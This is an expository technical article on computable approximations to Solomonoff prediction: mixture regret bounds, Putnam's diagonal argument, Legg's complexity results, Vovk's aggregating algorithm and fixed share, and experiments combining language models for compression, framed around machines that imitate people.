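# Computable approximations to Solomonoff prediction and their use as imitators of people

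## Solomonoff prediction and the guarantee of a Bayes mixture

Solomonoff prediction, also known as Solomonoff induction, is a method for forecasting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. The method takes a weighted average of the forecasts of every hypothesis that a computer program can express, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. If a computable process generates the sequence, the method's total expected error is finite, however long the sequence runs. No computer can carry out the method, so a good deal of later work has gone into computable predictors that keep part of this guarantee.

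Such a predictor might imitate a person. A record of what someone wrote or did is also a sequence, and a machine that predicts the person's next action well can take that action in their place. To know how reliable the imitation is and how much behaviour the machine must observe first, we need proofs about the predictor. Most of these proofs start from one short inequality about weighted averages.

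### Scoring a forecaster

A sequence predictor receives symbols from a finite alphabet one at a time. Before each symbol arrives, it assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can recast classification, regression and most other inductive problems as sequence prediction.

The probability that a predictor gives to a whole string is the product of its probabilities for each successive symbol. A predictor is therefore equivalent to a probability distribution over strings.

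The usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 0 gives an infinite loss. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log loss on a string x is −log of the probability of x. Regret is a predictor's total loss minus the total loss of another predictor on the same data.

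### The mixture inequality

Suppose there are several candidate models of the data and no way to tell in advance which is best. Call the set of candidates the model class. Give each model ν a prior weight w(ν), a positive share of belief before any data, with the shares adding up to 1. The Bayes mixture ξ gives each string the weighted average of the models' probabilities:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all models ν in the class.

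Forecasting with ξ amounts to Bayesian updating. After each symbol, the predictor multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave that symbol, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Its next forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by the new weights.

Every term in the sum is zero or more. Drop all the terms but one, and what is left cannot exceed the whole:

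ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x), for every string x and every model ν in the class.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the left side into the mixture's total log loss and the right side into the model's total log loss plus log(1/w(ν)). The mixture's regret to any model ν in its class is therefore at most log(1/w(ν)).

That is the entire proof, and it contains no assumption about where the data come from. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states the result as an optimality theorem that holds on each finite sequence. An adversary may pick the symbols, or they may follow no pattern that any model in the class describes, and the limit still holds. Nor does it grow with the length of the sequence. It is also cheap in the number of models: a million models with equal weights cost at most 20 bits of regret to the best of them, over the whole future. (The cost in computing time is another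 matter, since something has to evaluate a million models at every step.)

For example, suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.9. Each starts with weight 1/2, and three heads come up.

| Toss | Weight of the 0.9 coin before the toss | Mixture's probability of heads | Regret to the 0.9 coin on this toss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.363 |
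| 2 | 0.643 | 0.757 | 0.249 |
| 3 | 0.764 | 0.806 | 0.160 |

The fair coin gives three heads a probability of 0.125 and the biased coin gives 0.729. The mixture gives the average, 0.427. Its regret to the better coin is log₂(0.729/0.427), or 0.77 bits, which is below the limit of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With more heads, the regret would approach 1 bit without exceeding it.

After the third toss the biased coin has weight 0.854, and log₂(1/0.854) is 0.23 bits, which is what remains of the 1 bit. On any string, the regret so far plus the logarithm of one over the model's current weight equals log(1/w). If the mixture's regret relative to a model is already close to log(1/w), that model now has a high weight and the regret can grow only a little more.

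### When the true source is in the class

A predictor with low regret does nearly as well as the best model in the class, but the best model may be poor. Concluding that the forecasts are close to the truth requires a further assumption. Let μ be the distribution that generates the data. The problem is realizable if μ belongs to the model class; otherwise, the class is misspecified.

The natural measure of distance here is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another generates the data. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives, line by line, a bound on the total divergence between μ's forecasts and those of the mixture ξ. This total is the KL divergence between the two forecasts at each step, averaged over the histories that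 μ might have produced and summed over n steps. Because the logarithms add up to the logarithm of a product, the total equals the expected value under μ of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) over strings x of length n. By the mixture inequality, μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most 1/w(μ) on every string, so the total is at most ln(1/w(μ)) for every n.

The bound on KL divergence also bounds the squared error, which is the sum over possible next symbols of the squared difference between the two forecasts. At each step, this error never exceeds the KL divergence. If the 0.9 coin is the true one, the mixture's first forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.08 and a KL divergence of about 0.12 nats (natural-logarithm units). In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter combines these results into a convergence theorem, which states that the expected squared error, summed over all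 steps, is at most ln(1/w(μ)). An infinite sum of nonnegative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

If the source is deterministic, a predictor that always guesses the most probable symbol under ξ makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, however long the sequence. Whenever the guess is wrong, ξ assigned the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least 1 bit to the log loss. The total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits, so this also bounds the number of mistakes.

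The theorem bounds an average over everything μ might produce. The total divergence on an unlucky run can be much larger, so a guarantee that also covers rare runs must be weaker. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives classes of only two models where, with probability at least δ, the total divergence along the sequence exceeds a quantity that grows with the square of ln(1/δ). For equal weights and a one-in-a-million chance, this quantity is about 58 nats, while the average is at most 0.69 nats.

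Hutter points out two ways to loosen the realizability assumption. The source μ may be a weighted mixture of models in the class, or the class may contain a model whose total KL divergence from μ over the whole sequence stays below some constant c, in which case c is added to the bound. A model that is wrong by the same small amount at every step does not meet the second condition, because its total divergence grows without limit.

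### The Solomonoff prior

The obvious way to make the realizability assumption safe is to include every hypothesis in the class. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed deriving a sequence's prior probability from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. A universal machine is an idealised computer that can simulate any other, given a suitable program.

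Feed such a machine random bits, one coin flip per bit, and watch what it prints. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where the sum leaves out any program that is just a shorter successful one with idle bits at the end. Short programs dominate. Suppose that a loop of 50 bits prints ones for ever. Then a million ones in a row have a probability of at least 2^(−50) under M, whereas a million fair coin flips come up all heads with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

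Nothing in this definition looks like a Bayes mixture, but it is one. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, written K. For a distribution ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν's probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that M agrees, up to a constant factor, with a mixture over all distributions that a program can at least approach from below, with weights 2^(−K(ν)). (Strictly, M is a "semimeasure": some programs fall silent for ever, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff rescaled them.)

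Setting w(μ) to 2^(−K(μ)) in the general theorem gives the result that Solomonoff published in 1978. For every computable source μ, the summed expected squared error of M is at most K(μ) ln 2, up to a constant. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) gives half that bound because it counts the error on only one of the two binary symbols. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the halved bound is about 347, so the expected number of steps on which the forecast misses the true probability by more than 0.1 is at most about 35,000, out of infinitely many.

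The theorem does not determine when those steps occur. If a source prints only ones, then after n ones M assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to a zero coming next, and K(n) dips whenever n has a short description. Rathmanner and Hutter note the odd result that M assigns a higher probability to a zero after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. The effect is tiny, but it means the error need not decline smoothly.

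The bound of K(μ) ln 2 also depends on the choice of universal machine. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) notes that switching machines changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. Sterkenburg is right to be unimpressed by this, because for any given string, a suitable choice of two machines can make the difference as large as one likes. The bound is therefore small only if μ has a short description on the chosen machine.

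### Why nobody can compute it

To evaluate M(x), one must know which programs ever print x. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing anything may print on the next step, and no general procedure can distinguish it from a program that will never print anything. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a way to approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) to an estimate each time one of them prints x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but one never knows how far below M(x) it still is.

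Forecasts are harder to approximate than the prior itself. The probability of the next symbol is a ratio of two prior values. The estimates of both values rise at unknown rates, so the estimate of their ratio can move up or down. Sterkenburg observes that a later estimate of the ratio is then not even guaranteed to be better than an earlier one. A better formula would not solve this, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

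### Imitation as prediction

The demonstrator is the person to be copied, and the imitator is the machine that acts in the person's place. The sequence alternates between the demonstrator's observations and actions. Each model in the class is a candidate policy, a rule that gives probabilities for the next action given the history, and the mixture forecasts the demonstrator's next action. The imitator should sample its action from that forecast rather than always take the most likely one, because a machine that always turns left is a bad copy of a person who turns left 60 percent of the time.

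Solomonoff analysed a closely related problem, which he called "operator induction". An unknown source answers questions, and the predictor must give probabilities for the answer to a new question. If the shortest description of the source takes k bits, the expected squared error, summed over every symbol of every answer, stays below k ln 2. Solomonoff himself raised the objection that the errors would surely jump if the questions stayed on algebra until the errors were small and then switched to linguistics. He replied that a source who can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, so k is larger and the bound allows for the new errors. The theorem therefore still holds, but it gives little assurance to someone who relies on the imitator. The errors so far may add up to less than the bound, and the remaining errors it allows can occur on exactly the subjects where nobody has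 yet tested the imitator.

The Alignment Forum's article *Solomonoff induction* points out that the ideal mixture's model class contains an exact copy of the reader, at a very low starting weight because a person is so complex. If, for illustration, a person's policy takes a billion bits to describe, the bound on total squared error is about 690 million. Squared error at one step cannot exceed 2, so the bound rules nothing out until the demonstrator has produced about 350 million symbols. Prior knowledge shortens this period because the bound on future error depends on the right model's current weight, which rises with any earlier record that favours that model. Solomonoff suggested building such knowledge into the reference machine by giving useful concepts short codes.

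Acting also differs from forecasting because an imitator's actions become part of the history from which it predicts. Hutter extends the guarantee to decisions by bounding the extra loss from choosing by ξ instead of by μ, but he assumes that the choices do not influence what comes next, as when taking an umbrella does not change the weather. However, Rathmanner and Hutter report that, for a computable source, the probabilities that M gives to events in the entire future, and not only to the next symbol, converge to the true ones. An imitator that has watched for long enough could then carry on alone and behave almost as the demonstrator would have. The result gives no rate of convergence, so it does not establish how long the imitator must watch.

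### What a computable substitute gives up

A predictor that runs has to concede something: breadth of class, speed or exactness.

Giving up breadth means keeping only models whose weighted sum can be computed efficiently. Hutter mentions finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory. Their mixture is related to a prediction scheme that computers can evaluate quickly, and through that scheme to the Lempel–Ziv compression method. The mixture inequality still holds for every model in the class, but a narrower class is more likely to exclude the true source.

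A designer who would rather keep the class broad can run every program up to a certain length for a certain number of steps, and add up the weights of those that print the right string. This calculation is finite but slow, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs, and there are about a trillion programs of 40 bits.

Solomonoff proposed estimating the mixture's sum by keeping a finite number of large terms and gathering as much total weight as the available time permits, since no one can know whether a given term is the largest. A neural network that has learned to reproduce a mixture's forecasts is another kind of estimate. The proof of the regret limit uses only the fact that the mixture's probability for a string is at least w times the probability given by a model with weight w. An estimate can fall below that, and the limit of log(1/w) then needs a separate argument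 about the size of the error.

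## Why no computable predictor is universal

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to find a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam showed that no such formula meets both of his demands, which Sterkenburg separates in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*: the formula should eventually detect every pattern that a computer can generate, and a computer should be able to evaluate it.

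### Putnam's diagonal argument

Take any computable predictor p for sequences of zeros and ones, and use it to build a sequence D:

1. Run p on the empty string and write down the symbol that p considers less likely, or a 0 if the two are tied.
2. Run p on everything written so far and append the less likely symbol again.
3. Repeat step 2 for ever.

These steps are a program, so D is computable. But p never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above 1/2. It therefore loses at least 1 bit on every symbol, while a predictor that follows the three steps loses nothing. (A program that knows p's probabilities only to some precision cannot always recognise a tie. It can look for a symbol with a probability below 0.51 instead, and the argument goes through almost unchanged.)

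Laplace's rule, for instance, estimates the probability of a one as (ones seen + 1)/(symbols seen + 2). It starts at 1/2, a tie, so D begins with 0. The estimate then falls to 1/3, so the next symbol is 1. That restores the tie, and D continues to alternate between 0 and 1. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule loses at least 1 bit on every symbol.

If p is a Bayes mixture, the mixture inequality limits its regret to any model in its class to log(1/w), where w is the model's prior weight. Its regret to a model that predicts D perfectly grows without bound, so that model is not in the class. We can add it by forming a new mixture q that gives weight 1/2 to p and 1/2 to the model of D. Then q learns D quickly and never loses more than 1 bit relative to p on any data. But q is also computable, so it has its own diagonal sequence.

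As Laplace's rule shows, a diagonal sequence can be an everyday pattern that arises without anyone running the predictor. An imitator's demonstrator could also produce one on purpose, by looking at each forecast of their next action and doing the opposite.

Solomonoff's prior meets Putnam's first demand but not his second. Programs can approximate the prior from below, but Sterkenburg uses a variant of Putnam's construction to prove that they cannot approximate the forecasts this way. If a program could produce estimates that rise towards each forecast and never exceed it, a second program could use them to build a sequence. It would print 0s until the estimated probability of another 0 passed 1/2, then print a 1 and start again. Solomonoff prediction becomes confident of any computable continuation, so each run of 0s ends and the whole sequence is computable. But before every 1, the forecast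 gives 0 a probability above 1/2. The forecasts therefore fail to converge on a computable sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

Anyone using the forecasts must therefore decide when to stop improving an estimate and act on it. If they decide by a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### How complex a powerful predictor must be

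A more modest aim is to predict all *simple* computable sequences. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) worked out what this requires. His predictors make a single guess at each step and have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Complexity means Kolmogorov complexity for both predictors and sequences, and c is a constant that does not depend on n.

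For every n, some predictor of complexity at most n + O(log n) learns every computable sequence of complexity at most n. This predictor stores the number h of programs of n bits or fewer that print forever. To guess symbol k + 1, it runs all programs of n bits or fewer in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols. Of those h programs, it discards any that disagree with the data, then copies symbol k + 1 from the first remaining program in a fixed order. Once k is large enough, the h programs are exactly those that print forever, and any two that print different sequences already differ within the first k symbols, so the remaining programs all print the true sequence. Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, or 1,021 bits when n is 1,000.

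Any predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity at most n has a complexity greater than n − c, where c is a constant. The proof is Putnam's argument with the program lengths counted. A program for the diagonal sequence consists of the predictor plus a few fixed lines, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor had n − c bits or fewer, its diagonal sequence would have complexity at most n, so the predictor would have to learn a sequence constructed to defeat it.

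Together the two results imply that no program can calculate h from n. If one could, the predictor could store n, which takes only about log n bits, instead of h, and it would be shorter than the lower limit. The construction proves that the predictor exists but doesn't give a general way to build it.

Legg also shows that for every n there is a single computable sequence, of complexity at most n + O(log n), that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. It is the diagonal sequence of a predictor that always copies whichever of these shorter predictors has made the fewest mistakes so far. Each new symbol adds a mistake to the total of the predictor being copied. Since there are only finitely many shorter predictors, all of them make infinitely many mistakes.

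Legg's last theorem shows that, for any consistent formal system able to express the statement "p learns every computable sequence of complexity at most n", there is a number m such that, for every n above m, the system cannot prove this statement for any predictor of which it is true. The argument uses a program that, for a fixed n, searches the system's proofs for one of such a statement and prints the predictor it names. This program needs a constant number of bits plus about log n to specify n. If the search succeeded, the program would describe the predictor in roughly log n bits, which the lower limit of n − c rules out for large n. This step requires slightly more than consistency, because the statements that the system proves must also be true. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine, so the limit takes effect at a complexity of only about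 125 bytes.

Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That conclusion depends on measuring a sequence's difficulty by program length alone. However, he also shows that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol given by the first program that matches the data. Sequences that defeat it take exponential time to produce, so nobody will meet a long stretch of one. The theorems therefore do not rule out a simple predictor that eventually learns any source people are likely to encounter. But predicting the 51st symbol this way can take about 5 × 10^30 steps. Results from cryptography partly answer the separate question of what a fast predictor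 can learn.

### Two replies that do not fit together

Solomonoff prediction faces two familiar objections. The first is that its forecasts depend on the choice of universal machine. Defenders usually point out that, on data from any computable source, the forecasts based on two different machines both converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and so to each other. The second objection is that nobody can compute the forecasts. The standard reply is that computable approximations exist.

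In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that a defender cannot use both of these replies, because two computable approximations need not converge to each other, even when the source is computable. Sterkenburg reports this dilemma in his 2026 chapter.

The predictors p and q from earlier show how this happens. Both are computable, and q never does more than 1 bit worse than p. When the data is D, q gives the eleventh symbol a probability above 0.999 after seeing the first ten, while p gives it at most 0.5. More data never corrects p, so someone who chose p would keep disagreeing with someone who chose q.

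A defender might accept only approximations that give positive probability to the same infinite sequences. Each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, so the accepted ones would all rule out the same computable sequence. This is a substantive assumption about the data, the kind Solomonoff prediction was meant to avoid.

The dilemma is serious for anyone who claims that a computable predictor has Solomonoff's universality, but it matters less to a designer who has a particular class of sources in mind. If the true source belongs to the classes of two Bayes mixtures, both converge to it with probability 1, so the choice between them makes no difference in the limit. Neth's argument shows that we can't expect this for every computable source.

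### Is the ideal a useful guide?

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data, even though none of them could attain it. As Sterkenburg presents it, the case for this view resembles the case for ideal norms of rationality, which people can approach but not meet. One can limit the length and running time of the programs in Solomonoff's definition. As these limits go to infinity, the result approaches the original definition, so in a clear sense higher limits give a better approximation.

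The mixture inequality strengthens this answer by limiting how much each improvement can worsen prediction elsewhere. Extending p to q added at most 1 bit of regret, however long the data, and allowed q to succeed on a sequence where p's losses were unlimited. A designer who keeps widening the class in this way adds little prediction error, though possibly a lot of computing time. Sterkenburg's earlier paper makes the related point that for every computable hypothesis, some computable Bayes mixture includes it and will learn it if it is true. The Bayesian method is universal in this sense, although no single predictor made with it is.

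Even so, Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal offers much guidance. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits that make the predictor count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. The claim that machine learning is approaching the ideal would then be true no matter what researchers had built. The ideal also does not settle which machine to use or which of two approximations will do better on a realistic amount of data. And every approximation lacks universal reliability, which was supposed to make the ideal worth approaching. In his view, the ideal offers little more than the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and researchers would do better to study the inductive bias of their methods, meaning the assumptions that lead a method to succeed on some data and fail on other data.

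Sterkenburg's example is work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who found that neural networks with randomly chosen weights favour functions that a Lempel–Ziv compressor can describe briefly. He considers this an interesting discovery about the networks' bias, but he does not think that calling the compressor a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior explains why the networks predict well.

The defenders are right that, once someone has fixed a machine, raising the limits improves the predictor in the long run. But Sterkenburg's advice is more useful to a designer who has a fixed amount of computing power and must choose between predictors that are wrong in different places.

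### Every computable predictor has a class

In *Mechanical Turkeys*, the philosopher Gordon Belot builds on a 1972 theorem by the computer scientist Jānis Bārzdiņš to give an exact account of what computable predictors can learn. Some computable predictor that always produces a guess, whatever the data, can learn every sequence in a class if and only if one program can generate a list of computable sequences that includes the whole class.

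We can build the list for a given predictor by extending each finite string forever with the predictor's own guesses. If the predictor learns a sequence, then after its last mistake the sequence continues exactly as it guesses, so the sequence is on the list. Conversely, anyone who has a list can predict by finding the first sequence on it that fits the data and copying the next symbol. Adding every finite string followed by endless zeros to the list ensures that the search always finds something. Belot proves that the same condition holds for computable Bayesian predictors that become arbitrarily confident of the right answer.

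Predictors that may fail to answer are an exception. Belot describes one whose error rate falls to zero on every computable sequence. After n symbols, it searches the first log₂ n Turing machines for one that reproduces the data and supplies a next symbol. It makes at most about log₂ n wrong guesses in the first n symbols, but the search may never end until it includes a machine that computes the sequence. For the sequence that machine number 100 computes, an answer is certain only after 2^100 symbols. Adding a time limit makes the predictor always answer, but it then has a diagonal sequence.

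A guarantee for an imitator that runs on a computer must therefore specify a class of behaviour. If the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to that class, or is close to a member of it, the errors stay within a stated bound. Carnap's answer to Putnam already had this form. Putnam's example of a pattern that any good method should detect was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he would consider only laws of "finite span", in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam correctly objected that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law. A predictor restricted to finite spans will never learn that law, but its designer can state this limit before seeing any data.

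## Combining existing predictors with the aggregating algorithm

A model class can be a handful of existing predictors, such as a table of word frequencies and a few trained networks, rather than a mathematically defined set. Vladimir Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) introduced what is now called the aggregating algorithm, a general method for combining such predictors. It treats each predictor as a black box and uses only its forecasts. For suitable loss functions, its total loss exceeds the best predictor's by at most a constant, whatever the data.

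### How the algorithm works

Give N predictors weights that add up to 1. Choose a loss function and a positive number η, the learning rate, which controls how fast the weights react. Then, at each step:

1. Collect the forecasts. For each possible outcome, calculate the target −(1/η) · ln Σ vᵢ · e^(−η · lossᵢ), where vᵢ is predictor i's current weight and lossᵢ is what it would lose on that outcome.
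2. Issue a forecast whose loss will not exceed the target, whichever outcome occurs.
3. Observe the outcome, multiply each weight by e^(−η · lossᵢ), and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

Step 2 is not always possible. A loss function is mixable if, for some η, step 2 is possible with every set of forecasts and weights.

The regret bound follows from step 3. Before rescaling, the new weights add up to the sum inside the target's logarithm. The product of these sums over a whole run is Σ wᵢ · e^(−η · Lᵢ), where wᵢ is predictor i's prior weight and Lᵢ is its total loss. The algorithm's total loss is therefore at most −(1/η) times the logarithm of this expression. Keeping only predictor i's term, as in the mixture inequality, gives the upper bound Lᵢ + (1/η) · ln(1/wᵢ). With N equally weighted predictors, the regret to the best one is at most (ln N)/η.

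With log loss and η = 1, e^(−loss) is the probability that a predictor gave to the outcome, so step 3 is Bayesian updating. The target is minus the logarithm of the weighted average of these probabilities, which is exactly the loss of a forecaster who announces that average. The aggregating algorithm for log loss is therefore the Bayes mixture. With eight equally weighted predictors, its total loss exceeds the best predictor's by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits over a run of any length.

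Like log loss, a squared-error score of probability forecasts is mixable. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (2021) gives η = 1/2 for this score, so the total loss from combining eight predictors exceeds that of the best one by at most 2 ln 8, or about 4.2 units.

When the loss is the number of mistakes, the aggregating algorithm cannot always meet its target. Suppose half the weight is on predictors that guess 0 and half on predictors that guess 1. With η = 1, the target is a loss of 0.38 for either outcome, but a wrong guess loses 1. The bound for this case in *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies* (Vovk, 1999) is 2.63 times the best predictor's mistakes plus a constant. Randomising helps, but the expected regret of Hedge, a standard randomised method, still grows with √(T log N) over T steps (*Budgeted Online Active Learning with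 Expert Advice and Episodic Priors*, 2025). Vovk also proved that no method can keep the regret constant unless the loss is mixable, a result that *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) restates.

### When the best predictor changes

*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) points out that a Bayes mixture never has a lower total log loss than its best member, because the probability it assigns to the data is an average of its members' probabilities and cannot exceed the largest of them. This is a drawback when one predictor is good at a person's emails and another at their computer code. The mixture also adapts slowly. A predictor that falls 300 bits behind another during the emails must gain 300 bits on it during the code before its relative weight recovers.

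Herbster and Warmuth (1998) solved this problem in *Tracking the Best Expert* with a method called fixed share. After each Bayesian update, every predictor gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the others divide equally:

new vᵢ = (1 − α) · vᵢ + α · (1 − vᵢ)/(N − 1).

This is still a Bayes mixture, but its members are now schedules. A schedule names the predictor to follow at each step. The prior picks the initial predictor uniformly, and before each later step it stays with the same predictor with probability 1 − α or moves to one of the other N − 1 with equal probability. A schedule with k changes in T steps has prior weight

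(1/N) · (α/(N − 1))^k · (1 − α)^(T − 1 − k).

By the mixture inequality, the regret to that schedule is at most the logarithm of one over this weight:

log N + k log(N − 1) + k log(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) log(1/(1 − α)).

There are N^T schedules, but the algorithm can pool all the schedules that currently follow the same predictor, because their possible futures are identical. It therefore needs only one weight per predictor and updates each weight in constant time per step.

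With eight predictors, one million steps, ten changes, and α set to the true rate of change (about 1 in 100,000), the overhead is 3 bits for the choice of the initial predictor, 10 log₂ 7 or 28 bits for identifying the new predictor at each change, and 181 bits for the timing of the changes. This adds up to about 212 bits, or 0.0002 bits per step. If the best schedule's loss is just 0.01 bits per step lower than the best single predictor's, the total difference is 10,000 bits. Fixed share also keeps every weight above roughly 1 in 700,000 in this example, so a predictor with a very low weight can catch up with the highest-weighted one after outperforming it by about 19 bits.

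The designer has to choose α in advance. With α at 1 in 1,000, the penalty for the same ten changes can reach 1,574 bits. Koolen and de Rooij show that the penalty for a wrong rate can grow in proportion to the length of the run, and describe variants that learn the rate from the data. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to distribute the shared weight among the predictors. A good guess about which predictor comes next reduces the 28 bits in the example.

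### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

Many data compression programs instead take a weighted average of the logarithms of the predictors' probabilities, exponentiate the result and rescale it so the probabilities sum to one. This is called a geometric mixture, or a product of experts.

Suppose one predictor gives "tea" and "coffee" probability 1/2 each, and another gives "tea" and "water" probability 1/2 each. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives "tea" 1/2 and each of the others 1/4. A geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms instead, makes "tea" certain because it is the only word that neither predictor rules out. If the next word is "tea", the geometric mixture has a lower loss than either predictor. If it is "coffee", the ordinary average has a loss of 2 bits and the geometric mixture has an infinite loss. The log(1/w) bound therefore does not apply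 to geometric mixtures.

Mattern (2012) compared geometric mixing with averaging the probabilities in *Mixing Strategies in Data Compression*, using the same eight simple models on the 14 files of the Calgary Corpus, a standard test set. Geometric mixing needed 2.187 bits per character on average. Averaging needed 2.231 bits when gradient descent adjusted the weights and 2.265 bits with Bayesian weights, which Mattern had to keep above 1/256 to get good results. Bayesian weights did worse than gradient descent on every file. Bayesian updating concentrates the weight on whichever model is best overall, while gradient descent adjusts the weights toward the best blend.

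*Linear and Geometric Mixtures* (2013) proves upper bounds on the code length of both kinds of mixture when gradient descent is used to learn the weights. These bounds cover the mixing method of PAQ7, a well-known compressor.

An imitator samples its next action from the forecast, so the choice between averages and products also affects what it does. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) repeats an argument for products, which is that a word sampled from the average may have very low probability under most members, and they must then continue from a text that was improbable under their own forecasts. But in its experiments on combining language models with different vocabularies, some simple methods that generally worked with averages failed badly with products. A geometric mixture can rule out the right answer because of one badly mistaken member, so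 I would not use it without testing the members carefully.

### Trained networks as members

The proof treats each forecast as a set of numbers announced before the outcome, so it doesn't matter how a member arrived at them. A member may be a network with billions of parameters that nobody understands, and it may keep learning during the run. Koolen and de Rooij even allow for members that conspire to make the combined forecast as bad as possible. The proof requires only that every member give probabilities for the same set of symbols.

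However, the bound compares the mixture with its best member, not with the person. If the best of eight networks loses 0.5 bits per word more than a perfect model of the person would, the mixture loses at least 500,000 extra bits over a million words, and the 3 bits hardly matter. Guarantees for cases where no member resembles the person need further assumptions.

In *Where Should Learning Live?*, Kim, Park and Jeong (2026) give an example of low regret with poor results. Their system selects one configuration of a language model at a time instead of averaging forecasts. They ran it with Qwen3.5-9B on Spider, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Selecting among prompts alone gave lower regret within the available family than selecting both prompts and small add-on sets of parameters. But it produced more failures, because the prompt-only family left out the stronger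 configurations.

Kim and colleagues also account for how a system's own choices shape the history it then responds to. The mixture bound leaves this out because it scores every member on the record that actually occurred. An imitator that acts badly may steer a conversation somewhere a better member would never have taken it.

Computing time is the other omission. For some classes, such as trees of contexts, a shortcut gives the average over an enormous number of members at once. There is no such shortcut for arbitrary networks. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) explains that a conventional ensemble of language models must run every member for each token (a word or piece of a word). Eight networks of equal size need about eight times the computation of one.

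An imitator that has stopped learning can avoid most of this computation. Sampling a whole continuation from a Bayes mixture is equivalent to picking one member at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and letting it generate the rest, so only one network has to run. But a bad member with a weight of 5 percent has a 5 percent chance of generating the entire continuation.

### Experiments with language models

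Tacconelli (2026) tested Bayesian weighting of two predictors in *Nacrith*, a text compression program. One was SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, which started with a weight of 0.85. The other was an n-gram model, which counts what has followed the last one to four tokens earlier in the same file. A good compressor uses about as many bits as its predictor's total log loss, so smaller files mean better forecasts.

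Within a few dozen tokens the language model's weight was almost 1, and the n-gram model's weight eventually fell below 10^(−300). Mixing therefore gave practically no improvement. The possible loss was also small, because under ordinary Bayesian updating a starting weight of 0.85 limits the mixture's regret relative to the language model to 0.23 bits.

The n-gram model helped only through a separate rule, which used its forecast alone whenever that forecast had an entropy (expected log loss by its own probabilities) below 1.5 bits. On the first megabyte of a Wikipedia extract, adding the n-gram model this way cut the loss from 1.285 to 0.897 bits per byte. The gain is surprisingly large, because the language model takes in up to 2,048 recent tokens and should already predict many of the same repetitions. The rule also saves time by skipping the language model, which accounts for most of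 the computation. On an old consumer graphics card, the program settled at 20 to 30 tokens per second.

A single weight for each predictor in the pool cannot represent the rule "trust the counts when they give a confident prediction". A designer could add the rule to the pool as a third predictor. With equal starting weights, the mixture's total log loss would then exceed the rule's by at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Alternatively, the designer could learn weights that depend on the context, as gated linear networks do.

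In *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used geometric mixing to combine language models with a count of how often each symbol had appeared. They fitted the weight once, on a sample of 2,048 bytes, instead of updating it at every step. The table gives their results on Python programming tasks, converted to bits per byte.

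| Language model | Alone | With symbol counts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters | 5.25 | 4.32 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 3.28 | 2.93 |
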